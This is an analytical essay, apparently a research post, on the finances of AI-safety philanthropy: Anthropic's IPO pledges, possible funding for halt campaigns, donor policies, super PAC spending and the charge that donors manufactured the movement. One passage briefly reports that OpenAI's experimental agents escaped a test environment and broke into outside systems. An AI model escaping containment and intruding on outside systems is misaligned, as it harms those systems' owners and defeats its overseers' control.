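All seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) valued the pledge at $112 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. In March, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* had estimated the pledge at $37.8 billion. Each $10 change in the share price changes the pledge's value by about $13.5 billion.

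Anthropic has also set up its own charitable fund and committed 5 percent of its shares to it, according to the company's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) gives the number from the company's registration documents as 846,840,960 shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price. Anthropic's board may add up to 2 percent more each time the share price stays 50 percent above the previous milestone for long enough. The first milestone would be $124.50.

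Employees can pledge shares too, and Anthropic matches their gifts with more shares. About half of the staff take part. The matching programme cost Anthropic $541 million in 2025, about 76 times what MIRI spent that year.

Anthropic says all these commitments come to roughly 20 percent of its shares but doesn't break them down. If 5 percent is worth $70 billion, 20 percent is worth about $281 billion. Subtracting the fund and the founders' pledge leaves about $99 billion for employees' pledges and the matching shares.

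| Source | Rough value at $83 a share | Who chooses the recipients | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | The founders | They may give slowly |
| Public benefit fund | $70 billion | Anthropic's board, for now | No lobbying or political giving |
| Employees' pledges and the company match | $99 billion | Mostly individual employees | Many can't sell or give most of their shares before spring 2027 |

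These sums could shrink or take years to arrive. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give little at first, though he expects Anthropic's founders to eventually keep their promises.

Anthropic shares have failed to reach charity before. FTX invested $500 million in the company, and after the exchange collapsed, its stake sold for $884 million, which went towards repaying customers (Fortune, 2025). Jeff Kaufman, who works on biosecurity and wrote an early post about the coming donations, thinks the employees' money is safer. He argues that nobody could reclaim gifts of legitimately earned shares, even if the AI industry crashed.

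OpenAI's employees may have to wait longer for a similar windfall. In September 2026 the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a stock market listing "ill-advised", according to *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026).

### The fund and the founders

The public benefit fund is the least likely of the three to pay for a halt campaign. Anthropic has promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, which rules out much of what ControlAI does. The fund could still pay for research or public education at a charity like MIRI. But Anthropic wholly owns the fund, and a halt would end Anthropic's main business. Anthropic's directors decide where the money goes until the board sets up a separate way of governing the fund.

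An independent board might be more willing, but Anthropic's is only partly independent of the founders. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the founders hold 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, which elects three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees appoint their own successors, elects the other four. The trust could in principle choose directors who favoured bolder grants. So far, Anthropic has suggested large donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people, and its main example of a problem to address is AI's harm to workers.

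The founders have more freedom with their own shares, but they have also named priorities other than campaigns to halt or pause AI. *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei has explained the 80 percent pledge as a response to inequality. The US Treasury secretary said after the listing that at least one founder plans to give to a government savings programme for children.

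Amodei has also publicly opposed the campaigns' main demand, a general pause. In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He could consistently fund groups that work for pacing, but a large gift to MIRI would be hard to reconcile with the essay.

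### Could employees pay for a halt?

Employees are a better prospect, because halt campaigns need only a few of them to give. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees. If 1 percent of them gave $100,000 each, they would raise $5.3 million, nearly three times the amount MIRI raised from about 350 people in its December 2025 fundraiser.

Some employees at AI companies already pay for efforts to restrain the industry. Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation, says on its *Donate* page that it has received gifts from rank-and-file staff at all the frontier companies. Transformer counted $401,250 in donations from Anthropic employees to the campaigns of four politicians, including Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, whom supporters regard as champions of AI safety. Over a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. But people who want regulation or a slower race don't necessarily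 want to ban superintelligence.

The open break between Anthropic and parts of the safety movement could produce donors to campaigns for a halt or pause on frontier AI. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters on the day it went public. They demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human help. One of them was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

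Former employees like Coxon could matter out of proportion to their numbers. People who leave a company can often keep the shares they have earned, and in February 2026 Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of stock. Someone who left because of the danger has less reason to be loyal and may already have cash to give. The departures also leave behind employees who heard the arguments for leaving and stayed, and who are probably less likely, on average, to fund a campaign against their employer.

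Donors' financial interest is the most obvious obstacle, but for an ordinary employee it is weaker than it looks. Suppose an employee holds $10 million in shares and gives $100,000 to ControlAI. By ControlAI's own optimistic estimate, $50 million buys a 10 percent chance of a ban, so $100,000 buys about 0.02 percent. Even if a ban made the shares worthless, the expected loss would be:

$10,000,000 × 0.0002 = $2,000

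The gift itself would cost the employee far more than its effect on the share price, but the reverse would be true for a founder. After giving away 80 percent of their shares, the founders would keep about $28 billion between them, or $4 billion each. By the same estimate, a founder who gave ControlAI the whole $50 million would expect to lose a further $400 million through the effect on the share price.

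Employees' beliefs and loyalties are probably a bigger obstacle than their shares. Many joined Anthropic because they think the world is safer with a careful company at the frontier. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic wants to create "a race to the top on safety", in which companies compete to be careful. Holden Karnofsky, who now works there, has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down. An employee who accepts these arguments will see a halt as a mistake, regardless of its effect on the share price.

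Some will also hesitate to fund groups that attack their colleagues. Transformer wrote that it was reasonable to suspect PauseAI and MIRI would get little of the money. It expected more to go to groups that test AI models, do technical safety research or design rules that companies can accept. Transformer is not hostile to such groups, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving.

Much of the employees' money may not go to AI causes. Some will go to malaria prevention, animal welfare or election campaigns. Donors with little free time may let advisers choose the recipients. Coefficient Giving invites people who want to give at least $250,000 a year to join its funds, and Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation offer similar services. Money given this way will tend to follow the advisers' priorities, and Coefficient Giving's have not included halt campaigns. Its chief executive,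 Alexander Berger, told Smith that he had "basically no idea" how much it would receive, because Anthropic's donors are separate individuals. A few employees who choose their own recipients could still make a large difference to a small campaign group.

Kaufman argued that if the expected windfall will soon bring large sums to the charities a donor cares about, the donor's own dollars are worth more before then. This applies much more to safety research than to halt campaigns. If Anthropic's employees mostly avoid PauseAI, a small gift to it will be about as valuable in 2028 as in 2026, and donors who want to fund neglected work will have a stronger reason to choose it. PauseAI can't wait to find out, because its leaders expected it to run out of money months before most Anthropic employees could give.

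### What recipients will accept

Even if employees offer money, a campaign has to decide whether to take it. One commenter quoted by Transformer warned that critics could easily portray groups with such donors as "a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders". A group might also go easier on a donor's employer, perhaps without noticing.

Encode refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives of frontier AI companies, but accepts gifts from those companies' ordinary employees. The rule excludes the people with the most power over a company's policy but keeps a source of money that could grow quickly. It still allows some donors who have profited from AI, since Encode's funders include SFF, which distributes Tallinn's money.

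Other groups have different rules. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It told Transformer that it is usually stricter in practice. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, also turns down personal donations from employees of frontier companies. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, accepts money from the companies themselves.

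MIRI had no published policy on gifts from frontier companies' employees when Transformer looked in March 2026. None of the other groups' rules, as Transformer and Encode describe them, would clearly have barred Moskovitz's gift to MIRI, because he was an investor rather than an executive or employee. A halt campaign that wanted to avoid Anthropic's influence would need a rule that also covered investors, which could exclude Tallinn's money too.

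Disclosure matters as much as the wording of a rule. Outsiders can search the Dutch PauseAI foundation's donor list for people connected with AI companies, but if ControlAI announced a rule, they could not check whether it was being followed. Gifts from Anthropic's staff would be particularly difficult for PauseAI US because Holly Elmore has attacked people who work at AI companies.

A halt campaign is at less risk of going easy on a donor than an evaluator like METR. An evaluator makes many technical judgments that outsiders can't easily check, and a slight bias could affect any of them. MIRI's main demand is public and simple, so people would notice if it stopped asking for a halt after receiving a large gift, or made an exception for Anthropic. MIRI could still change in subtler ways, such as criticising OpenAI more often than Anthropic.

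Dependence on the share price is harder to avoid. Bass argues that groups funded with Anthropic stock need the company to survive. This fits MIRI poorly, since MIRI wants governments to stop the company's main work. Stan makes a similar point more carefully, arguing that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly relies on money that rises and falls with those companies' valuations. If a law or a disaster caused AI shares to crash, donations could dry up just as governments were deciding what to do.

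A campaign that receives Anthropic shares can protect itself by selling them immediately, as MIRI did with its largest cryptocurrency gift in 2021. It would lose little influence by selling. Zinner notes that the shares Anthropic uses for its matching programme carry no vote on general matters, so a charity could not use them to press for a slowdown from within.

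## How much money there is, and whether donors manufactured the movement

In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg reports that Sacks was relying on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict AI regulation or a moratorium. She traces much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried, and concludes that the movement is "a top down one". Her October 2026 map puts the total at $2.879 billion, about 71 percent of it from Coefficient Giving.

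The charge that donors manufactured the movement can be serious even if no donor paid a protester. A few rich people could have funded the institutes that study the danger, the fellowships that place staff in government, the journalists who cover AI and the campaigners who quote all of them. A voter who heard the same warning from a professor, a Senate aide and a YouTuber would think three people had reached the same conclusion independently, when one donor might have supported all three.

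Donors have funded some of the media about AI. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of the news site Transformer. FLI has paid for 30 projects that make videos and other content about AI safety, and it states on its application form that it plans to spend $100,000 a month on them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### What the billions consist of

Weiss-Blatt's total combines past grants, transfers to affiliated organisations, recommendations and projected commitments. Only the past grants are certain to have reached somebody who could spend them, and most of those did not pay for a halt campaign. Coefficient Giving accounts for 71 percent of the total, or about $2.04 billion. It has given its AI money mainly to research, training and policy work, and probably gave the halt groups little or nothing while they were campaigning.

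Transfers between organizations can cause the same money to be counted several times. Buterin gave money to FLI, and some of it went to the Lightcone Foundation, back to FLI and then to PauseAI US as a $200,000 grant. Adding up every gift and grant along the way could count that $200,000 four times.

Adding SFF's recommended awards to Tallinn's own giving also counts much of the money twice. Tallinn pays matching pledges, such as most of MIRI's 2025 award, only if other donors give. Projected commitments are even less certain. In 2022, for example, some groups that were expecting money from FTX's Future Fund never received it.

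*The $43 Billion Machine*, by the conservative campaign group the Bull Moose Project, gives a far larger figure. It counts $5.9 billion that effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic have already spent, and $37.8 billion that they have pledged. The pledged amount, 86 percent of the total, matches Transformer's March 2026 estimate of what Anthropic's seven founders had promised to give away. The founders have not promised that money to any AI campaigns. At the price of Anthropic's stock market listing, their promise was worth $112 billion, so the same method would show the total nearly tripling during 2026 without any new donations.

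The $5.9 billion figure also has problems. Bull Moose Project attributes $3.9 billion in grants to Coefficient Giving, almost twice Weiss-Blatt's figure, probably because it includes grants for causes such as global health. It also counts more than $611 million in political donations from donors including Reid Hoffman and Reed Hastings, and says that 99.8 percent went to Democrats. But in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, the organization's president, Buzzetti, applies the same percentage only to donations from Anthropic's founders, board and employees, so at least one of the two claims is probably wrong.

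Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* points out that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which Trump's former chief of staff oversees. These ties are a reason to check the Bull Moose Project's numbers, but they don't show that the numbers are wrong. Coefficient Giving's grants are likewise a reason to check the work of the people it funds.

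### An estimate for the halt groups

A better method is to count each dollar once, in the accounts of the group that finally spends it. Tallinn's money counts when MIRI spends it, and FLI's grant to PauseAI US counts only as spending by PauseAI US. This method also avoids double-counting old gifts, such as the cryptocurrency that MIRI received in 2021 and later used to pay for much of its campaign.

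The table applies this method to 2025, in millions of dollars.

| Group | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| PauseAI Global and PauseAI US | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| ControlAI | 1.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| FLI's own campaigning | 0 | 5.8 | 19.5 |
| Total | 8.5 | 18.7 | 37.9 |

Only MIRI's figure is its known spending for the year. The low figure for PauseAI adds PauseAI US's 2024 income to what the Dutch foundation usually received in a year before FLI's large grant. The high figure assumes that during the year the foundation spent everything it had ever received and PauseAI US was already spending its 2026 budget.

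ControlAI's low figure is roughly the cost of paying fifteen staff. The other two figures are based on the group's remark that it could grow a hundredfold, which is weak evidence, but the best available.

The total depends most on how much of FLI's spending is counted. FLI spent $19.5 million on things other than grants in 2025, including $5.8 million on media and outreach. Some of this paid for its campaign to prohibit superintelligence, but FLI also works on nuclear war and other subjects, so the amount to count is certainly more than zero and less than $19.5 million.

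The table leaves out some support whose value nobody can work out from public records. PauseAI's national groups raise their own money, and PauseAI France employs staff. Some of the video makers and organisations that FLI supports may argue for a halt. Volunteers have also done a great deal of work for PauseAI.

None of these gaps is likely to change the comparison with Weiss-Blatt's total of $2.879 billion. If the halt groups had spent the high figure each year from 2023 to 2025, the sum would be about $114 million, or 4 percent of that total. With the middle figure, the share is about 2 percent. If half of Weiss-Blatt's total turned out to be transfers and projections, these shares would double, to at most about 8 percent.

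### What the industry's side spends

Leading the Future is the largest political group opposing strict AI regulation. It is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Pixel Envy, it raised $125 million in 2025, three to fifteen times what the halt groups spent that year.

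But much of this money was not spent on elections. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that Leading the Future and its affiliates had spent $28.4 million by mid-October 2026 and still had more than $20 million. They received no new donations in the previous quarter, and Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff objected. Together, the spending and remaining cash come to well under half of the $125 million. Some of the rest may have been promised but never paid, or gone to other uses, such as the $10 million campaign by its sister group, Build American AI. The industry's headline totals therefore require as much caution as Weiss-Blatt's.

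Hashim and Irwin write for Transformer, a site that depends on Coefficient Giving, although their figures come from official filings. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, puts the network's cash at $34 million. It also reports that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog believes this broke disclosure rules.

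Even the amount that certainly reached voters is large compared with the halt groups' budgets. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores in a single congressional primary, more than the $7.1 million MIRI spent in total in 2025.

The groups that fund candidates who favour regulation are much closer to Leading the Future in size. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) with three connected PACs, wants more transparency and stronger oversight of AI. It had raised $80 million by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). At least $20 million of that came from Anthropic, which does not allow it to be spent on elections.

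*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks together spent $21.3 million for or against Bores. If that count is compatible with Hashim and Irwin's, the side that wanted regulation spent about $13 million on the race, considerably more than Leading the Future did, but Bores still lost.

Public First does not campaign for a halt. One of its largest donors is building frontier AI, and that company's chief executive, who personally gave $1 million, opposes a general pause. Pixel Envy describes the contest between the two networks mainly as a dispute over whether OpenAI's allies or Anthropic's write the rules. Adding Public First's $80 million to the middle estimate for the halt groups would make them look more than five times as well funded as they are.

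Both networks hide some of their donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises Public First for funding election work through a group that can keep its donors secret, and says that Build American AI almost certainly has undisclosed donors. Innovation Council Action, a pro-Trump group, has the same legal form. It was supposed to bring $100 million to the industry's side, but Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found that it had reported no federal election spending as of June 2026.

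### Did the money create the fear?

Sacks supported his claim with a poll in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He attributed the gap to "propaganda money." But the two countries differ in many other ways, including press freedom. Sacks would need to show that Americans became more hostile to AI as donors spent more, and that people who heard less from the same donors in other countries did not.

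People also seem to worry mostly about dangers that these donors didn't pay anyone to publicize. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the public is afraid of cheating, bias and job losses rather than extinction. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Americans were turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centers long before the debate about extinction reached most of them.

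A survey of 3,467 British adults also suggests that donors did not create the general distrust of AI. The researchers asked people to read about one of several harms from AI and then measured how willing they were to act. Extinction came last, with 14 points out of 100, according to the online essay *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. If donors had created the distrust, extinction should be one of the public's main reasons for it. The essay also compares the 300 people at PauseAI's London march with the more than 1,800 who signed a petition that stopped a data center in one small Pennsylvania town, but that comparison is less fair because signing a petition takes a minute and a march takes most of a day.

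The timing is also awkward for Sacks's theory. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a series of posts that received more than 170 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's safety teams, publicly agreed with him that AI could kill everyone. Polling by Blue Rose Research suggested that the importance people attached to AI rose more in a week than it had in the past year, according to Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*

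That year had included FLI's superintelligence statement and ControlAI's paid videos. This campaigning apparently drew less public attention than a resignation that cost donors nothing. But the poll measured attention, and people can notice a warning without believing it.

Those who say donors manufactured the movement can answer that the posts spread so far because donors had spent years preparing the audience. Wang makes a similar argument about the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that OpenAI's experimental agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into outside systems. Two days later a congressman introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and on 28 July *Pacing the Frontier* appeared. Wang calls this a premeditated effort to win support for a slowdown.

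His evidence consists mostly of connections between people. Page Hedley, whose nonprofit helped with the letter, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016. Hedley also worked in 2024 and 2025 for Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund. But that fund had collapsed more than a year before Hedley joined. These connections show that the organisers knew one another and shared some funders, but not that a donor planned the campaign, and no donor caused OpenAI's agents to escape.

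The speed of the response does show that people were ready to act, and donors pay partly for that readiness. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, and Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called for one in October. Politicians might have reached that position without MIRI's book or ControlAI's briefings, but fewer people would have had a draft treaty to show them. Donors probably did much more to turn fear of AI into a specific demand than to create that fear.

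The midterm elections also suggest that money has limited power to change what people think about AI. Most of the Republicans AI super PACs supported lost, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Sledge found that only 5 percent of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and the observers he interviewed thought the PACs had realised how unpopular AI had become. If tens of millions of dollars couldn't make voters friendlier to the industry, it is hard to believe that the halt groups' smaller budgets made them hostile. The comparison isn't perfect, because it is easier to encourage a fear people already have than to talk them out of it.

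The funders have said little in reply. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson told Roytburg that leaders across the political spectrum share its view of the risks. In 2026 the organization, now called Coefficient Giving, declined to comment to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and Tallinn did not respond. Coefficient Giving could answer Weiss-Blatt much more effectively by publishing how much of its AI money has gone to influencing the public.

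Adelstein instead replies that the number of rich people who believe in a danger has no bearing on whether it is real. That is correct, but it doesn't settle whether donors manufactured the movement, because a manufactured movement could still be right about superintelligence.

### Are advocates paid to be alarmed?

Some critics direct the charge at individuals. One argued online that if Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares announced that the risk of extinction was extremely low, MIRI's donations would probably dry up and both men would lose their jobs. Yudkowsky was paid about $600,000 in 2024, which gives the argument some weight.

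Yudkowsky replied that he had received a one-time gift of cryptocurrency that did not pass through MIRI. As he understood it, the donor partly wanted him to have enough savings to speak freely or change his mind. Others in the discussion put the gift at around $1 million. One said that in his place they would have offered to give the extra money away, and refused it if the donor insisted they spend it on themselves. Another thought the gift was probably not the best use of $1 million but could see the case for it, because it gave Yudkowsky a defence against this accusation.

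He also pointed out that he had already changed MIRI's mission twice, first to alignment and later to warning the public. The first change meant telling MIRI's main funder in 2001 that alignment might have to come before the project they were paying for. He expects he would still have a job after a third change.

The change in 2001 is good evidence of independence, because Yudkowsky risked losing the person who was paying for his work. But he became more worried both times, so neither case shows how donors would react if he became less worried. The people who gave to MIRI in December 2025 had just read an appeal for money to stop superintelligence. The personal gift is a better answer, since someone with savings can afford to lose a job, but it protects only Yudkowsky, not the rest of MIRI's staff.

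The theory fits badly as a general explanation. Maxime Fournes worked for PauseAI full-time for two years without pay. Coxon gave up a job at one of the world's most valuable companies to say what he did, and Hubinger said much the same while still working there. Axios reported that some people suspected Hubinger's warning was marketing for Anthropic before its stock market listing. That is possible, but telling investors that a company has no plan for controlling its main product seems unlikely to help sell its shares.

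### Who promotes the charge

After Coxon's resignation, attacks on AI safety advocates increased sharply on X. Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine types of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising the evaluator METR. All nine types had existed before the resignation and became much more common immediately after it.

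Many of the most active accounts were connected to Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Andreessen Horowitz or the White House. Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX". Johnston concludes that the accusation of running a concerted messaging campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

Johnston acknowledges that some of the heaviest posters had no known ties to the industry, and that a few were on the left and dismissed the warnings as industry hype. He couldn't establish whether several other commentators had links to AI companies. He also agrees that safety groups have plenty of money and deserve scrutiny.

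Johnston chose the accounts because they were making these attacks, so his data can't show what share of all criticism comes from the industry. He also looked mainly at one social network. Many people reacting independently to the same news could also explain the sudden increase after a famous resignation. Johnston had investigated Leading the Future before and is hardly neutral. His analysis shows that people with a financial or political interest spread the charge widely, but, like Wang's, it doesn't prove that anybody coordinated them.

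A smaller case has more direct evidence of deception. Johnston and the journalist Taylor Lorenz connected Build American AI to two X accounts that pretended to be on opposite sides, according to the newsletter Obsolete. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked people who worry about AI. The other, "John Doomer", posed as one of those people and posted violent rhetoric of the kind that critics have blamed for real attacks. Leading the Future had earlier blamed an outside vendor when reporters found its network using a platform to smear the industry's critics. It said it had not known about the platform and had stopped working with the vendor.
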